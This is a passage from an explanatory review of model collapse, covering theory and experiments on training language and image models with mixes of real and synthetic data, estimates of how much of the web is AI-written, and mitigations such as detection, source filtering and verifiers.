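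Sampling bias creates a threshold for the share of real data in their model. For a fair coin and a temperature *T* below 1, solving the equation shows that the loop returns to 50:50 only if the real share is at least 1 − *T*. At *T* = 0.5, half of the data must be real. With only a third, the loop drifts to about 79:21 in favour of a randomly determined side. The mean calculation therefore lacks a threshold only when sampling is unbiased.

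### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on data with a constant synthetic fraction. They define collapse as the point where larger training sets stop lowering the error on real data. In their analysis, as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this.

Their main result concerns a single round of linear regression, which predicts a number from *d* input features. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, whose predictions differ from the true rule's by *c*² in mean squared terms. With *n* training examples and label noise of variance *σ*², the test error is approximately

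*σ*²*d*/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stays above a fixed minimum unless the synthetic fraction goes to zero. Weighting does not remove this minimum either, because with enough data the best weight on the synthetic examples approaches zero.

At 1% synthetic data, however, the floor is only 0.0001*c*². If *c*² equals the noise variance, the floor exceeds the ordinary error only with more than about 10,000 examples per feature. With 10% synthetic data, about 100 examples per feature are enough. In experiments with small neural networks on handwritten digits, the error leveled off as the training set grew. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 on children's stories, synthetic text slowed the improvement, but they did not observe the plateau they predicted.

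The floor exists because collecting more data does not reduce the error in the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed a loop in which each improved model generates the next batch of synthetic data. After many rounds, the error approaches *σ*²*d*/*n* divided by *p*(2 − *p*). Synthetic data therefore increase the error by the same factor as in the mean calculation with fresh data, and larger training sets lower the error again.

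Both results can therefore be correct. If the synthetic data's errors come only from finite samples, they shrink as the datasets grow, and any constant share of real data is enough for the error to keep falling. Errors from sampling bias or a flaw in the generator persist, so even a small synthetic share eventually limits how much a larger dataset can reduce the error.

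## Training on a web where real and synthetic data accumulate

Most proofs of collapse assume that developers discard each generation's data before training the next model. Developers of large language models tend to keep old data and add to it. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) cite these figures in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* as a sign that data accumulate over time, and they tested a training loop that keeps all earlier data.

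### Keeping all earlier data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They had each model generate as many stories as the original collection held. They then either replaced the previous training set with these stories or added the stories to it, and trained a newly initialised model on the result. When they added stories, only a quarter of the training set was original by the fourth generation. The table shows the models' test losses converted to perplexity.

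| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 |
| Llama 2, about 125 million parameters | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

The bias from sampling at a temperature of 0.3 ruined the replacing loop within four generations but hardly affected the accumulating one. Dataset size alone does not explain the difference, because GPT-2's perplexity still rose to 8.8 when a fully synthetic dataset grew at the same pace.

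Perplexity even fell in the loops that accumulated data, probably because the models trained for longer. Each model made a single pass through its data, so a dataset four times as large required four times as many training steps. In a run with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered perplexity from 12.9 to 9.8 by the fourth generation, whereas three passes through the original stories alone lowered it to 7.3. The "real" data, TinyStories, were also unusual because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

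When data accumulated over eight generations, the error of a diffusion model of molecule shapes stayed roughly flat. The error of an image model trained on celebrity faces kept rising, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also dispute Alemohammad and colleagues' conclusion that fixed real data only delays the decline. They think the error levels off in the face-image loop where data accumulate. So few generations can hardly settle this, but theory for simple models supports levelling off.

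In linear regression with the same amount of new data in every generation, replacement multiplies the first model's error by *n* after *n* generations. Accumulation multiplies it by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation. It is 5.2 times the original if each generation trains on a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool.

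The share of real data therefore tends to zero while the error stays bounded. But the last model is still up to 64% worse than the first, which trained only on the real data. In this setting, a developer who wants to avoid any harm from synthetic data would do better to leave it out.

Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 real examples. They also derived a formula for the final expected variance of a bell curve that is refitted each generation to all the data accumulated so far. With 100 samples per generation, that variance is 98.4% of the original.

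Accumulating data may not always prevent collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier image experiment in which the model collapsed, apparently only when each generation added twice as many synthetic images as the pool already held. Turgeman and Tirer proved that when estimating the mean of a bell curve, synthetic batches of any size can at most double the initial squared error. Finite sampling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse in the image experiment.

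### A fixed training budget

Kazdan and colleagues also tested their compromise, in which each model trains on a constant-size sample from the growing pool. After 100 generations, a sample of 1,000 items contains about ten real ones. Across five kinds of model, the test error was higher than with the full pool but lower than when new data replaced old, and it usually levelled off. A likely reason is that the sample mixes the output of all earlier generations, so no single model's errors dominate.

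This result suggests that the share of real data predicts damage poorly. Kazdan and colleagues compared it with the number of real examples by fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on many mixes of real and synthetic examples. The number of real examples, suitably transformed, accounted for 59% of the variation in test loss, and the logarithm of the real share accounted for 34%. Both effects were statistically significant.

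With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones improved the model. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. Models trained on some all-real sets did better than models trained on mixed sets with ten times as many real examples. These comparisons cover only one round of fine-tuning, so they show how a mix affects the next model but not what would happen after many rounds of training on model output.

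### When fresh real data keep arriving

In all these accumulating loops, the only real data are in the first batch. Nothing later corrects that batch's sampling error, so the model's error may stay bounded without shrinking. The web also gains new human writing, which developers cannot reliably separate from the synthetic text around it. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this case for a bell curve in any number of dimensions, giving every item in the pool equal weight.

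Suppose the pool's average is off by some amount. New synthetic items scatter around this wrong average, while new real items scatter around the right one. If a share *pₜ* of the new batch is real and the batch makes up a share *wₜ* of the enlarged pool, adding it removes on average a fraction *pₜwₜ* of the error, which is also the share of the enlarged pool that is new real data. After many generations, the remaining share of the original error is the product of all the factors 1 − *pₜwₜ*, which goes to zero exactly when the fractions *pₜwₜ* add up to infinity.

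Turgeman and Tirer proved that the same condition decides everything else too. The estimated mean, the covariance and the whole distribution converge to the truth if and only if

∑ *pₜwₜ* = ∞.

With batches of constant size, *wₜ* is roughly 1/*t*. Any fixed share of real data above zero is then enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A share that shrinks like 1/ln *t* is also enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√*t* is not. At generation 10,000, these shares are about 11% and 1%.

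The faster the pool grows, the smaller the share of real data needed. If every batch is as large as the existing pool, *wₜ* is always one half, and even a real share of 1/*t* is enough.

However, convergence can be extremely slow when *p* is small. The squared error has a part inherited from earlier estimates, which shrinks like *N*^(−2*p*) as the pool size *N* grows, and a part from new sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/*N*. The slower of the two determines the overall rate, which is *N*^(−2*p*) when *p* is below 0.5 and 1/*N* when it is above.

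| Real share of every batch | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | about 10¹⁵ times |

At exactly 50%, the requirement is slightly more than double. The error can also rise before it falls. In a loop that starts with 20 real items and adds 10 items per generation, the squared error of the mean first grows by 25% with 10% real data and by 62% with 1%. In practice, a nonzero share of real data can therefore bring no visible progress.

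### A test with images

Turgeman and Tirer tried the same set-up on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model. They started with 5,000 real photographs and added 5,000 images in each of eight further generations, without labelling them as real or synthetic. The last column of the table gives the FID of a model trained only on the real images in the final pool.

| Real share of each new batch | FID after nine generations | FID from the pool's real images alone |
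|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 25% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The first model's FID was 33.8. Every loop with fresh real photographs improved on that score, and the loop without them got worse. More real data meant a lower FID in every later generation. With 75% real data, the curve ran roughly parallel to the all-real curve and 3 to 4 points above it, which fits the prediction that a minority of synthetic data raises the error without changing how fast it declines.

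The loop with 25% real data departs from the theory. Its FID dropped to about 27 by the third generation and then stopped improving, although another 7,500 real photographs were added. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that the simple training procedure or the small model may be responsible.

More specifically, the stall may have come from a change in the training procedure, since the two began together. From the fourth generation on, this loop alone carried weights forward from the previous model and used a lower learning rate, while the others trained from scratch. The stall could also reflect a lasting flaw in the generator, which more data from the same generator would not remove. Each loop ran only once, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

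### How much of the web is synthetic

For a training loop that draws on the web, the relevant *p* is the share of newly added training text that is real. No one seems to have published measurements of this share, but researchers have estimated how many web pages contain AI text.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. They ran one detector on every page and a second on English text. They estimated how often the detectors raise false alarms using pages from before 2022, which can contain hardly any AI text, and how often they miss AI text using collections of known AI text. After correcting for both errors, they estimate that 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval from 22.9%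 to 24.4%. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages without English.

In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure, with signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English pages sampled from the July 2026 crawl. They used the same main detector but a different cutoff, and they did not correct for its errors. For missed pages to explain the whole gap between 10% and 33%, their cutoff would have to miss roughly 70% of AI pages. That is possible, since a stricter cutoff misses more, but the narrow interval from Visokay and colleagues probably understates the real uncertainty.

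Both figures include pages that people wrote long before chatbots existed. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random sample. Still, Pew Research Center cites a study by Dolezal and colleagues that used the Internet Archive and also found AI text in 35% of newly published websites.

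The highest recent estimate is for articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the company Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024. The two have been roughly equal since. Visokay and colleagues note that a 2026 update from Graphite shows a stable share of AI-written articles through early 2026. All of these figures are far below a 2022 Europol estimate, also cited by Axios, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

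If these estimates are about right, the real share of new pages is between 50% and 65%, close to the point where convergence slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model. The real share of training text could be quite different. Pages vary in length, and a page counts as AI text even if a person wrote it and a model only edited it. Developers also remove duplicates and low-quality pages and add books, code and licensed material. The theory also assumes that all synthetic text comes from the latest model in one loop, whereas the web's synthetic text comes from many models.

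### Detecting synthetic text

Perfect detection would let developers discard synthetic items or give them less weight. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, discarding them would have lowered the final FID from above 27 to 13.8 in the loop with 25% real data, but only from 13.5 to 10.3 in the loop with 75%. The theory also predicts a larger gain when real data are scarcer. When real items make up most of each batch, perfect detection multiplies the effective sample size by at most a constant. For a pool of a million items with 5% to 10% real data in each batch, the effective sample size grows by a factor of about 1,000.

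Actual detectors are much weaker. The main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text in one benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. At those error rates, if a new batch is 25% real and developers delete everything the detector flags, the batch becomes 53% real, enough to cross the threshold in Turgeman and Tirer's model.

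For other languages, the detector caught only 36% of AI text, so the same batch would become 34% real at best. The theory also assumes that the remaining items are a fair sample of both real and synthetic data. Detectors are more likely to miss synthetic text that resembles human writing, and false alarms cluster on particular websites, so deletion could bias the sample.

### Filtering by source or quality

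Developers can also select pages by domain, without identifying the author of each one. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. At those rates, about 94% of the pages in a crawl restricted to .edu and .gov domains would contain no AI text.

Filtering out the least central websites, those with the weakest links from other sites, lowers the AI share of the training data but also reduces its variety. The most central websites have an AI share of 11.6%, but they hold under 3% of the pages. Small businesses, local clubs and personal sites fall mostly into the least central groups, where the AI share reaches 27.5%. Dropping them removes much of the unusual human writing that models lose first when they collapse.

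Quality filters carry a similar risk if they favour typical text, as in Le's test of keeping only the most probable samples.

### Checking outputs with a verifier

In mathematics, programming and other fields with checkable answers, a verifier can add information that the generator lacks. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 90% of the accepted answers are then correct. If the verifier's errors do not depend on the model, repeated training does not necessarily amplify the model's mistakes.

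Correct output can still lack variety, however. In the logic experiment by Briesch and colleagues, a perfect verifier would have accepted all the later output, even as the model came to produce only a single expression. Training therefore needs a check for repetition or a supply of new problems as well as a verifier.

### Pretraining on synthetic mixtures

The largest experiments with synthetic text look more encouraging than the loops. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models on natural web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text reached the same validation loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

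Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training only on generated textbooks gave notably worse results in many subject areas. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training data.

Rephrasing may work well because the generator rewords a human-written page and does not have to supply the facts itself. Most collapse experiments instead train on samples generated without a source to reword.

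It also covers only one round of training. A 30% synthetic share that speeds up one model's training could still slowly reduce variety if each model rephrased the text for the next over many generations. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the process and track rare cases as well as average loss.

Deployed models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. This is good evidence against a rapid, general collapse under current data collection and selection, but only weak evidence that synthetic web text does no harm. Developers have also changed model sizes, training methods and data selection, and there is no comparison model trained on an equally large web without AI text. AI text was also rare before 2023, so few generations of models have trained on web data containing much of it.

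A model can improve and still miss most of the improvement that entirely real data would have brought. In Turgeman and Tirer's experiment, the loop with 25% real data lowered FID from 33.8 to about 27. Using the same number of new images, all real, lowered FID to 9.7.
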